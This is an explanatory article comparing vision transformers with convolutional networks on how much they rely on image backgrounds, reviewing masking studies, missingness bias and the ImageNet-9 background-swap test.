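# Background and foreground reliance in vision transformers compared with convolutional networks

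## The two kinds of network and what it means to rely on the background

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tractor" or "tabby cat". Current classifiers are neural networks, which contain millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a large collection of photographs. The standard collection is ImageNet-1k, with about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

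The labelled object usually fills only part of a photograph. Its pixels, which researchers mark with a box or a closer outline (a segmentation mask), are the foreground. Everything else is the background, including any other objects in the picture. The background helps predict the label, because tractors are mostly in fields and ships are mostly on water. A network trained only on labels isn't told which pixels belong to the tractor, so it can learn to use the field as evidence for the label. This improves its accuracy on ordinary photographs but can cause mistakes when the tractor is on a motorway.

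Convolutional networks (CNNs) and vision transformers are both widely used. CNNs build their features from small sliding filters, so they combine distant regions of an image only over many layers. Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, let distant regions interact directly. Since much of the background lies far from the object, researchers have asked whether the two kinds of network use the background differently.

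### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network scans an image with filters, which are small square grids of weights, commonly three by three. It lays a filter over one spot, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and moves on to the next spot, using the same weights throughout. The result is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers run new filters over these maps, and the network reduces the resolution of the maps at intervals. At the end it averages each map over all positions, and a last layer turns the averages into one score per class.

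A unit in the first layer depends on a 3×3 square of pixels, and a unit in the next layer on a 5×5 square. After n layers of k×k filters that move one pixel at a time, the square is n(k−1)+1 pixels wide. This is the theoretical receptive field, and it overstates what a unit responds to in practice. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much a unit's value changes when each input pixel changes slightly. Pixels in the middle of the field influence the unit through many paths and pixels at the edge through few, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian bell curve. The region with a real influence is the effective receptive field. For a simplified network with uniform filter weights, its radius (one standard deviation) is

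$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

The effective radius grows in proportion to filter width, but only with the square root of depth. Twenty layers of 3×3 filters have a theoretical field 41 pixels wide but an effective radius of less than 4 pixels. By the same formula, it takes 120 such layers to match a single layer of 31×31 filters. Real CNNs depart from this model because coarser feature maps widen the effective field, while shortcut connections past layers narrow it.

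Measurements on trained networks show the same pattern. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced RepLKNet, a CNN with filters of up to 31×31, and measured how much each pixel influenced the central unit of a network's last layer. In a 101-layer CNN of the older ResNet type, half of the total influence came from a central area covering 3.2% of the image. That area was 3.9% of the image in a 152-layer ResNet and 43.2% in RepLKNet.

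These percentages are for test images 1,024 pixels wide, whereas most classifiers work at 224. An area of 3.2% is a square about 183 pixels across, which would cover most of a 224-pixel input. The final averaging step also includes every position. A CNN with small filters can therefore always use the background, but its narrow field limits how early in the network, and how closely, background and object can interact.

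### Vision transformers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, ViT. It cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, so a 224×224-pixel image gives 14×14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16×16×3 = 768 colour values, which a learned matrix converts into a vector, the patch's token. The network adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each location, to the tokens because the order of the patches would otherwise not affect the output. An extra token, the class token, starts with no image content and is updated with information from the patches as it passes through the layers. The network predicts the label from this token's final value.

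The tokens exchange information through self-attention. From each token the network computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. Stacking them as rows of the matrices Q, K and V gives

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where d is the length of a query or key vector. Each row of QKᵀ compares one token's query with the keys of all tokens. The division by √d keeps the numbers in a workable range, and the softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to one. The new content of a token is the average of all the values under these weights. Several such operations, or heads, run side by side in every layer, followed by a small network that processes each token separately.

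Unlike a convolution, self-attention lets distant patches interact in the first layer, such as a patch of tractor wheel and a patch of ploughed field at the other end of the picture. A convolution also uses the same weights for every image once training has ended, whereas self-attention computes new weights from each image. Nothing in the self-attention formula favours either the object or the background, and how far the heads of a trained network reach has to be measured.

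This freedom means that ViT needs more training data. Every layer of a CNN is designed to combine information from nearby points and use the image's two-dimensional layout, while ViT has to learn almost all spatial relations from examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViT, when trained only on ImageNet-1k and without strong regularisation, scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size. When trained on 14 million to 300 million images, it overtook them. In many comparisons, the ViT models have therefore learned from far more images than the CNNs.

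### Model families, pretraining and augmentation

Pretraining is a long first round of training on a large collection of images. Fine-tuning is a shorter round that adapts the network to a particular task, here usually sorting images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k. Besides ImageNet-1k, the main pretraining collections are ImageNet-21k (called ImageNet-22k in some papers), with about 14 million images, and JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of about 300 million.

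| Family | Kind | Reach of one layer | Usual pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CNN | mostly 3×3 filters | ImageNet-1k |
| BiT | CNN, scaled-up ResNet | mostly 3×3 filters | ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M |
| ConvNeXt | CNN with transformer-era design and training | 7×7 filters | ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k |
| RepLKNet | CNN with very large filters | up to 31×31 filters | ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k or 73 million private images |
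| ViT | Vision transformer | whole image | ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M |
| DeiT | Vision transformer, same design as ViT | whole image | ImageNet-1k, with heavy augmentation |
| Swin | Vision transformer | windows of 7×7 patches | ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k |

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced ResNet in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, using shortcut connections to train networks of up to 152 layers. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) scaled up pretraining on large labelled collections and then fine-tuned the models on each task.

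*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced Swin, which restricts self-attention to local windows. Its first patches are 4 pixels wide, and each window is seven patches wide, so the first windows span 28 pixels. Every other layer shifts the windows by three patches, which connects neighbouring windows. Removing the shift lowered ImageNet accuracy from 81.3% to 80.2%. Swin also adds a learned bias inside the softmax that depends on the relative position of two patches. Between stages it merges groups of 2×2 patches, and by the last stage one window covers a whole 224-pixel image. Swin's self-attention therefore has a narrow reach in its early layers. RepLKNet follows Swin's overall layout but replaces the attention with large filters, which give it a wide reach.

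Training methods alone can substantially change a network's accuracy. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) built ConvNeXt by modifying a 50-layer ResNet step by step to resemble Swin. The first step changed only the training, using vision transformer methods and 300 passes through the data instead of 90, and raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Later design changes raised it to 82.0%, above the 81.3% of a Swin of similar size. Enlarging the filters from 3×3 to 7×7 contributed 0.7 points of that later gain.

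Better training did even more for ViT. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) presents DeiT, which has the same architecture as the base-size ViT and was trained on ImageNet-1k alone. At an input size of 384 pixels, it reached 83.1% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for ViT trained on the same images.

Much of the new recipe is augmentation, which alters training images so that the network generalises better. Random erasing blanks out a rectangle, Mixup blends two images together with their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. When Touvron and colleagues removed parts of DeiT's augmentation, accuracy at 224 pixels fell from 81.8% to as low as 75.8%.

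Augmentation can also change what a network learns about backgrounds. Touvron and colleagues describe a photograph labelled "cat" of a large landscape with a small cat in one corner. A random crop may leave out the cat but keep the label, so the network trains on landscape as an example of "cat". Random erasing can have the same effect when the erased rectangle covers the object. When the rectangle falls elsewhere, the network trains on incomplete scenes, which resemble the images in some tests of background reliance.

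One variant of DeiT learns partly by reproducing the labels that a CNN assigns, a procedure called distillation. Its predictions differed from that CNN's on 10.2% of images, compared with 13.3% for DeiT without distillation. Comparisons between transformers and CNNs should therefore treat the distilled variant separately, because it has partly learned from a CNN.

### Three questions about reliance

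The phrase "relies on the background" covers three separate questions:

- Can the model classify an image from the background alone?
- Does it lose accuracy when the background is removed?
- Is it misled when the background is wrong, for instance when it belongs to another class?

Different tests of background reliance can give very different answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model separates cows from boats by adding an object score to a background score, and outputs "cow" when the total is positive and "boat" when it is negative. Model A gives a cow +5 and a pasture +2, and a boat −5 and the sea −2. An empty pasture scores +2 and an empty sea −2, so Model A classifies every photograph correctly from the background alone. A cow on a blank background scores +5 and a boat −5, so removing the background does not reduce accuracy. A cow at sea scores 5 − 2 = +3, so the output is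 still "cow".

Model B differs only in its background scores, which are +6 for pasture and −6 for sea. It also classifies perfectly from backgrounds alone and loses no accuracy when they are removed. But its total for a cow at sea is 5 − 6 = −1, so it labels every such cow a boat.

The opposite pattern is also possible. If a model used Model A's scores but required a total above 6 to output "cow", the cow in its pasture would pass with 7, while the cow alone and the pasture alone would both fail. The model would have zero accuracy when shown only the background, and removing the background would also reduce its accuracy on cows to zero.

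General accuracy also affects the result. If better training raised Model B's object score from 5 to 7, the cow at sea would total +1 and the error would disappear, even though the model would give the background as much weight as before. A more accurate network can look less dependent on the background for this reason alone. Removing the background also leaves an unusual picture with a blank surround, which may cause part of any loss in accuracy.

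The common measures of background reliance test different things. BG-Gap tests the effect of a wrong background. It is accuracy with a background from the same class minus accuracy with one from a random class. Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) compares the harm from noise on the object with the harm from noise on the background, which is closer to testing the effect of removing the background. A claim about background reliance therefore means little if the reader doesn't know which test was used.

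### Three accounts of the difference

Researchers give three main explanations for why they do or don't find a difference between the families, and each may be partly right.

The first explanation is self-attention itself. A transformer computes new attention weights for each image, which would let it combine object and context in ways that fixed filters cannot. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) compared ViT with BiT and attributed ViT's greater robustness to altered and unusual images to self-attention and better pretraining. If attention is the cause, a difference should remain when a CNN has an equally wide receptive field and equal training.

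On the receptive-field account, the important factor is how much of the image a unit can take in, whether through attention or large filters. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, found RepLKNet comparable or superior to ViT on six robustness benchmarks and concluded that self-attention is not the only way to achieve robustness. Ding and colleagues had made a similar argument about shape, because RepLKNet classified images by shape over texture more often than Swin did.

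The remaining explanation is that pretraining data, augmentation and overall accuracy account for the difference. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) objected that one earlier comparison used transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k but CNNs trained only on ImageNet-1k. They tested ConvNeXt, BiT, ViT and Swin themselves and found no clear winner. They concluded that self-attention by itself does not stop a network from using the background, but they also suspected that the design details ConvNeXt borrows from transformers help close the gap.

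## Hiding the object or the background

The simplest test of background reliance is to hide either the object or the background in a photograph and have the network classify the rest. If the network still answers correctly when the object is hidden, that suggests it can use the background. An error when the background is hidden is harder to interpret, because the mask itself may have caused it.

### Masks drawn from bounding boxes

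Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) noticed that images generated to activate a ViT's internal units had better backgrounds than those generated from CNNs. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, they then compared four ViTs with four CNNs by hiding either the object or the background in photographs. They used photographs from the ImageNet-1k training set with bounding boxes, rectangles that annotators drew around objects. If a photograph had boxes for several kinds of object, they kept only those for the labelled class. They masked everything outside the boxes in one copy of the photograph and everything inside them in another.

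The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. In the ViT names, B and L stand for the base and large sizes, and the number is the patch width in pixels. MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121 are smaller CNNs.

| Network | Whole image | Background only | Object only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.22 | 31.59 | 95.64 |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.44 | 28.10 | 93.91 |
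| ViT-L/16 | 99.57 | 33.69 | 96.18 |
| ViT-L/32 | 99.32 | 31.07 | 93.89 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.00 | 18.69 | 89.69 |
| ResNet-152 | 98.85 | 19.68 | 90.74 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.09 | 15.94 | 86.84 |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.55 | 17.53 | 89.58 |

The last two columns appear to be percentages of the whole-image score, not raw accuracies. The heading includes the word "normalized", and the caption of a companion table gives the calculation. If so, ViT-B/16 has a raw accuracy of 94.9% on objects alone and 31.3% on backgrounds alone, compared with 87.9% and 18.3% for ResNet-50. Random guessing would give 0.5%.

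The companion table uses top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's first choice. The ViTs kept 15% to 19% of their whole-image accuracy when shown only the background, and the CNNs kept 8% to 10%. The CNN rows may be out of order, because ResNet-152 has the highest whole-image top-5 accuracy of the four CNNs but the lowest top-1 accuracy. Such an error wouldn't affect the comparison between families, since every ViT does better than every CNN on both kinds of masked image.

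The ViTs were therefore better at classifying from the background and also lost less accuracy when it was hidden. Relying more on the background doesn't have to mean relying less on the object, because either part of a photograph can be enough to classify it, as for Model A in the cow-and-boat example. ViT-B/16's two raw accuracies add up to 126.2%, so it classified at least 26.2% of the photographs correctly from either part alone. ResNet-50's add up to 106.2%, so the overlap could be as low as 6.2%.

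A network that handles blank areas well would also score higher in both columns, regardless of how it uses backgrounds, because both kinds of masked image contain a large blank area. The test can't distinguish this tolerance from better use of the visible part. It also doesn't show how much weight a ViT gives to a background that conflicts with the object, because no photograph in the test contains such a conflict.

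### Problems with the comparison

Bounding boxes separate the object from the background imperfectly. A box around a wolf also contains some of the grass and snow at its feet. Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that this leaked background may help the ViTs more, because they are better at using it. If so, the object-only column would understate how much the ViTs depend on the background. Boxes are more reliable for removing the object, since they usually contain all of it, but the blank rectangle still shows the object's position and proportions, which may hint at its class.

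A bigger concern is that the networks had already trained on these photographs, so they could have memorised that a particular beach goes with a particular label. With nothing hidden, ViT-B/16 reached 92.4% top-1 accuracy on the training photographs, compared with 84.2% on ImageNet's validation set, which contains 50,000 photographs kept out of training. ResNet-50 scored 87.7% on the training photographs, while a standard ResNet-50 scores about 76% on the validation set. Memorisation probably raises the background-only scores of both families, by an unknown amount.

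The networks also differed in their pretraining. The CNNs came from torchvision, a standard software library whose usual CNNs are trained on ImageNet-1k alone. The ViTs came from a public repository, and Ghiasi and colleagues don't state their pretraining data or input size, but they had a validation accuracy of 84.2%. Paul and Chen list 83.97% for a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, whereas the same model trained only on ImageNet-1k reached 77.9% in the original ViT work. The ViTs were therefore almost certainly pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many photographs as the CNNs' training set. They may also have used 384-pixel inputs, as the original ViT did after fine-tuning, instead of the 224 pixels usual for the CNNs.

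Higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the gap. ViT-B/32's whole-image accuracy is between those of ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, but it kept 28.1% of its accuracy on backgrounds alone, compared with 18.7% and 19.7% for the two CNNs. Pretraining and model size remain possible causes. The models differ considerably in size, with about 87 million weights in ViT-B/16 and 26 million in ResNet-50. DeiT, a ViT without the extra pretraining data, would have been a useful control, but the masking table doesn't include it.

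### The same pattern among CNNs

Two years earlier, before ViT appeared, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues had found a similar double pattern in *Time for a Background Check!* (2020). They tested 32 networks, from small CNNs designed for phones to large ones trained on about a billion images. In one experiment they covered the object with a white patch, and in another they replaced the background with plain white or a texture.

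The networks that were more accurate on unmodified photographs did better in both experiments. Covering the object reduced top-1 accuracy from 74.3% to 0.89% for ResNet-18, from 80.7% to 1.55% for ResNet-101, and from 87.4% to 5.88% for ResNeXt-101, a very large CNN. Replacing the background reduced every network's accuracy, but less so for the stronger ones.

A network can therefore become better at using backgrounds and less dependent on them without any self-attention. The background-only score rose more than sixfold from the weakest to the strongest of these CNNs, while the ViTs in Ghiasi and colleagues' test scored less than twice as high as ResNet-50 on top-5 accuracy. General strength or pretraining is therefore a plausible explanation for the ViTs' lead, although this comparison doesn't show that either is the cause. More data may raise the background-only score mainly by making a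 network more accurate overall. EfficientNet-B1, a smaller CNN, scored 3.78% on backgrounds alone, and a ResNeXt-50 trained with about a billion images scored 3.75%. Their whole-image accuracies were also close, at 83.6% and 84.6%.

Sehwag and colleagues reported much lower background-only scores than Ghiasi and colleagues. ResNet-101 kept 1.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.25% for ResNet-50 in the later top-1 table. One reason may be that Sehwag and colleagues used validation photographs, which the networks couldn't have memorised. They also removed photographs in which the object covered less than 5% or more than 70% of the image, leaving 31,801 of the 50,000. Most networks still gave the right answer when a very small object was masked, so including these photographs raises the background-only score. These choices may have changed the result by a factor of almost five, more than the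 difference between ViTs and CNNs in the later test.

Sehwag and colleagues also point out that box masks can't hide objects the annotators missed. In one photograph, for instance, annotators boxed only some of the ants, so the "background" image still contained the labelled class. Because such errors affect all networks, the researchers recommend comparing a network's scores with those of a baseline network instead of treating them as absolute measures of background use.

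### Blacking out small squares

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) hid many small squares of each photograph instead of one large area. They divided each 224×224-pixel photograph into a 14×14 grid of 16-pixel squares, which matched the patches that ViT and DeiT use, and set the pixels in some of the squares to zero. They call this procedure PatchDrop.

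With half the squares hidden at random, ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of the validation photographs correctly, no better than guessing. DeiT-S, a small DeiT with about as many weights as ResNet-50, classified 70% correctly. DeiT-B, the base-size model, classified 37% correctly even with 90% of each photograph hidden.

Random squares fall on both the object and the background, so this result shows that the networks differ in how well they tolerate missing squares, but not whether they differ in how much they rely on the background. Naseer and colleagues therefore added two targeted versions using DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels whose last attention layer tends to pick out the main object. Salient drop hides the squares to which DINO gives the most weight, and non-salient drop hides those with the least. The transformers were more robust than ResNet-50 in both versions. In one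 set of examples, DeiT-B's accuracy fell from 81.7% on whole photographs to 68.1% and 71.3% under the two targeted masks, although it is unclear from the caption which score belongs to which mask.

The drop levels in these targeted tests are percentages of DINO's total weight, not image area. Half of the foreground weight may lie in only 10% of the pixels, so "50% salient" and "50% non-salient" can hide very different areas. The salient mask also doesn't stop at the object's outline. At 100% it covers the whole image, and in a later study that used the same method, every network scored 0.1% at that level. No level of salient drop hides exactly the object and leaves the background intact.

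High accuracy under salient drop is also ambiguous. The network may be recognising the object from its remaining parts, or it may be relying heavily on the background.

### Stronger CNNs under the same test

ResNet-50 is an old design and a weak representative of CNNs. Paul and Chen compared a much stronger CNN, a large BiT, with ViT-L/16, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Using a method called Cutout, they hid randomly placed square regions in 1,000 validation photographs.

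| Share of image hidden | BiT accuracy (%) | ViT-L/16 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79 | 83 |
| 5% | 76 | 82.3 |
| 10% | 75 | 81.4 |
| 20% | 72.4 | 77.9 |
| 50% | 52 | 60.4 |

At 50% masking, BiT lost 27 points and ViT lost 22.6, a small difference compared with the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50. The CNN's size, its pretraining and the shape of the mask all changed at once, so the test doesn't show which of them helped BiT. BiT's starting score of 79% is also suspiciously low. Paul and Chen list 84.7% for this model on ImageNet, and a sample of 1,000 photographs would rarely produce a gap that large by chance. The setup may have put BiT at a disadvantage before any masking.

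Chen and colleagues repeated the random, salient and non-salient drops with RepLKNet, a CNN with large filters. All the models they compared were similar in size and accuracy, except for a ResNet-50 baseline. When half the squares were hidden at random, the accuracy of ResNet-50 and BiT collapsed, while RepLKNet and ViT lost much less. At the most extreme levels, RepLKNet overtook ViT. At 50% salient drop, RepLKNet lost 25.1 points and ViT-B lost 44.4. A CNN can therefore be more robust than a ViT to the loss of salient squares, although a version of RepLKNet with 3×3 filters did not keep this advantage.

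Chen and colleagues suggest that robustness to salient drop is the main reason RepLKNet does well in tests with changed backgrounds. The link is uncertain because salient drop is ambiguous. Classifying an object correctly when much of it is missing is a different ability from ignoring a misleading background.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) provides the widest comparison. It focuses on state space models, a newer type of network that reads image patches in sequence and carries information along as it goes, but it also tests ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin. The 5,000 validation photographs used must have been unusually easy, since even ResNet-50 scored 96.70% before any masking.

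Their table of random drops has ten rows, although its heading gives levels from 10% to 90%, which would be nine. The first row must show the unmasked photographs, because its results are practically identical for every size of square, which would be very unlikely if anything had been hidden. The second row therefore shows a 10% drop. At that level, ResNet-50 fell from 96.70% to 75.27%, while ConvNeXt-T, the smallest ConvNeXt in the test, fell only from 97.24% to 96.49%. At 50%, ResNet-50 scored 2.43% and ConvNeXt-T scored 70.07%.

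The results for a 50% drop also depend heavily on the size of the hidden squares. In this table, T, S and B mean the tiny, small and base sizes of each model.

| Network | 16-pixel squares | 8-pixel squares | 4-pixel squares | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.43 | 0.56 | 1.46 | 11.85 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.07 | 23.89 | 5.17 | 26.13 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.76 | 58.05 | 34.97 | 47.28 |
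| ViT-S | 85.10 | 25.91 | 8.96 | 23.24 |
| ViT-B | 89.21 | 39.97 | 15.24 | 43.27 |
| Swin-T | 91.05 | 85.40 | 41.57 | 18.84 |
| Swin-B | 93.25 | 88.36 | 69.11 | 31.09 |

With 16-pixel squares, the transformers have the best scores. With 8-pixel squares, ConvNeXt-B is well ahead of ViT-B, even though ViT-B was the one pretrained on ImageNet-21k. When single pixels are hidden, ConvNeXt-B has the highest score and Swin-T falls below ConvNeXt-T.

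How well the mask aligns with a transformer's patches partly explains these results. Hiding half of the 16-pixel squares leaves half of ViT's patches intact. With 8-pixel squares, each patch contains four squares, so only about one patch in sixteen stays intact, although the hidden area is the same. Swin's patches are 4 pixels wide, so masks of 16, 8 or 4 pixels all leave half of them intact, but hiding single pixels damages almost every one. Alignment doesn't fully explain the results, because Swin-T's accuracy also halves between 8-pixel and 4-pixel squares.

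Naseer and colleagues had checked for this problem by changing the grid size and by shifting the mask out of line with the patches. DeiT stayed ahead of ResNet-50, so alignment can't explain the gap between them. The gap shrank considerably with a 4×4 grid, whose squares are 56 pixels wide. Large blocks can remove every useful part of the object, which leaves little for either kind of network to use.

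Malik and colleagues ran salient drop with 16-pixel squares and again got a different ranking. At the 50% level, Swin-B scored 92.98%, ConvNeXt-B 92.60%, ViT-B 85.34% and ResNet-50 44.78%. ConvNeXt-B, a modern CNN, nearly matched Swin-B and clearly beat ViT-B, so the large gap between ResNet-50 and the transformers doesn't apply to CNNs in general.

A network can also be robust to random drops without self-attention. VMamba-B, one of the sequence-reading networks, scored 90.89% with half of the 16-pixel squares hidden, slightly more than ViT-B. MambaVision-B, which combines this design with transformer components, scored only 78.92%.

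The losses also vary in size between studies. At 50% salient drop, ViT-B lost 44.4 points in Chen and colleagues' test but only about 12 in Malik and colleagues'. Easier photographs probably explain some of the difference, and the two ViTs may have been trained differently. Scores from different masking studies should not be combined into one ranking.

### How a blank region disturbs a CNN

Another experiment by Naseer and colleagues suggests that missing content doesn't fully explain ResNet-50's poor results. They shrank each photograph to 128×128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224×224 image, so the whole object and background were still visible. DeiT-S classified 62.9% of these images correctly and ResNet-50 only 5.4%. The smaller scale may have caused some of the loss, but missing content can't have, so a blank surround can apparently ruin ResNet-50's predictions even when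 it hides nothing.

There are two likely reasons. The border of a black square is a sharp edge, and the early filters of a CNN respond strongly to edges, so later layers receive a pattern of lines and corners unrelated to the scene. Images with black squares are also rare in ordinary training data, so the CNN has not learned to ignore the squares.

A further test by Naseer and colleagues suggests that the damage starts early in the network. They set randomly chosen values inside ResNet-50 to zero. Accuracy fell to 0.14% when they zeroed 25% of the values entering the first main group of layers, but was still 73.57% when they zeroed 75% of the values just before the final averaging step. The final average evidently tolerates many missing values, while zeros near the start do far more harm because every later layer builds on the distorted result.

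Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, use "missingness bias" for errors caused by how researchers hide a region rather than by the loss of its contents. They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S on 10,000 validation photographs, blacking out 16-pixel squares for ResNet-50.

As more squares went black, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few classes that resemble the mask, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was hidden, its predictions were largely unrelated in meaning to its original ones. This happened even when the researchers removed the least important regions first, according to a map of how strongly each region affected a ResNet-50's output. These regions tend to lie in the background, so a researcher unaware of missingness bias would conclude from this test that ResNet-50 depends heavily on the background.

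Changing the fill colour doesn't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues tried the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, with similar results. Blurring the hidden region reduced the bias, but blurred regions still contain information about the scene. The bias was also weaker with very large squares, so the box masks of Ghiasi and colleagues, which hide one large area, may disturb CNNs less than scattered squares do. However, Jain and colleagues didn't test such masks on ImageNet.

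Removing an image region is cleaner with a transformer than with a convolutional network. A convolution needs a value at every point of the grid, so something has to fill the gap, while self-attention works on any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens for the hidden patches after adding the position embeddings, so the remaining tokens kept their original positions and the attention weights were divided among them alone. With this method, ViT-S usually kept its original prediction or changed to a related class, even with large parts of the image missing.

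Comparing a CNN on blacked-out images with a transformer on deleted tokens puts the CNN at a disadvantage, because only the CNN has to process the mask. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested ViT-S on blacked-out images. It did worse than with deleted tokens but still much better than ResNet-50. Naseer and colleagues used black squares for both families, so token deletion can't explain their results.

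Jain and colleagues also tested the effect of hiding a specific part of the context. They trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S to list all the objects in photographs from MS-COCO, a dataset with 80 kinds of object, then removed the people from 21,634 photographs, except where they overlapped another object's bounding box. The ViT's list of the remaining objects changed less than the CNN's. This is close to a test of background reliance, since a person is part of the background when the task is to recognise a bicycle. However, the researchers blacked out the people for the CNN and deleted their tokens for the ViT, so the mask itself may again have caused some of the CNN's changes.

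The bias also affects tools that estimate which regions matter to a network, such as LIME. LIME hides many random combinations of regions and estimates each region's importance from the changes in the output. A common check is to remove the highest-scoring regions and see how quickly the prediction changes. For ResNet-50, removing LIME's top regions changed predictions no faster than removing random ones. For ViT-S, where regions were removed by deleting their tokens, removing LIME's top regions had a clearly greater effect than removing random ones. A LIME map that highlights the background is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary ResNet-50 relies on it.

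### Random erasing and CutMix

If unfamiliarity is the problem, training on incomplete images should reduce it. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half of the patches removed at random. ResNet-50 then kept its predictions far more often when patches were blacked out, and LIME's choices became distinguishable from random ones. Retraining changed ViT-S little. Much of ResNet-50's weakness therefore comes from ordinary training rather than a fixed limit of convolution. However, the retrained network may use backgrounds differently from the original.

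Standard training recipes can unintentionally have a similar effect. Random erasing and CutMix both create artificial edges and train the network to classify from what remains visible. The DeiT and ConvNeXt recipes include both, while the usual ResNet-50 recipe includes neither. This could explain why ConvNeXt-T lost less than one point at a 10% drop while ResNet-50 lost 21. But ConvNeXt also has wider filters, and its first layer splits the image into separate 4×4-pixel squares, much as Swin's does, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from training.

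Naseer and colleagues' tests with shifted masks give some further support to the idea that augmentation helps transformers tolerate masking. When the mask no longer lined up with the patches, ViT-L lost much more accuracy than the DeiT models. They point out that DeiT was trained with extensive augmentation and ViT-L was not, although ViT-L is also far larger. Without such augmentation, a transformer's tolerance of masks may depend more on whether its patches stay whole.

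Augmentation can't be the full explanation, however. Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S on ImageNet-1k with only random crops and horizontal flips, leaving out CutMix, Mixup and similar methods. The networks were close in size, at 26 million and 22 million weights. ViT-S was still much more robust, including when both networks received the same kind of blacked-out images. This is the best-controlled evidence here that architecture affects how a network handles missing regions. It covers ViT-S against ResNet-50 and several other CNNs with small filters, but not ConvNeXt or RepLKNet.

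Naseer and colleagues also trained DeiT models on a version of ImageNet in which painting styles replace the natural textures. They used no augmentation, because further changes to these images made training unstable. The DeiT models again kept more of their accuracy under PatchDrop than a ResNet-50 trained on the same images.

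## Replacing the background with another one

Masking leaves a blank area and never places the object on a conflicting background. Researchers can avoid both problems by cutting out the object and pasting it onto the background of another photograph. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard test of this kind, ImageNet-9, before ViT appeared. Later studies have used it to compare vision transformers with convolutional networks, with conflicting results.

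### How ImageNet-9 works

Xiao and colleagues merged 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine groups: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The test set has 450 photographs per group, or 4,050 in total. To test a network with 1,000 outputs, researchers convert its prediction into one of the nine groups, so mistaking one breed of dog for another doesn't count as an error.

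Each photograph has a single bounding box, which an algorithm called GrabCut uses to find the object's outline and cut the object out. To prepare a background, the researchers removed everything inside another photograph's box and filled the hole by repeating a strip of the scene outside it. They avoided neural networks for this step because one might, for instance, fill a gap in a flower with an insect. They checked the test images by hand and discarded cut-outs that missed the object or kept much of its old surroundings.

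The Original version of the test set contains the unmodified photographs. In Mixed-Same, each object appears on a background from another photograph of the same class, and in Mixed-Rand, on a background from a randomly chosen class. BG-Gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k scored 96.2% on Original, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, so its BG-Gap was 6.0 points. If the random backgrounds are drawn equally from all nine classes, about one object in nine still gets a background from its own class. A gap of 4.0 points would mean that a background from a different class lowers accuracy by about 4.5 points.

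### What the subtraction removes and what it leaves in

Pasting leaves rough edges and small traces of the old background. Both mixed sets have these flaws, so Xiao and colleagues compared them with each other rather than with the original photographs. ResNet-50 lost 13.9 points when objects moved to other backgrounds of the same class, and another 6.0 when the background came from a random class. Comparing the random-class set with the original photographs would therefore have given a drop of 19.9 points instead of 6.0.

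Paste artefacts may not explain all of the 13.9 points. The bird group covers 52 ImageNet classes, so the "same-class" background for a seabird may be a forest. BG-Gap does not measure any harm from such a mismatch.

The subtraction also works fully only if pasting lowers a network's accuracy by the same amount in both sets. A thin rim of old grass around an animal may be less visible on another meadow than on a road. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) tested the effect of pasting alone, using cut-outs from COCO photographs. Li pasted 800 objects back onto their own backgrounds and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than eight. Of 20 classifiers, two failed this check on one set of photographs and six on another, so pasting alone affects some networks more than others.

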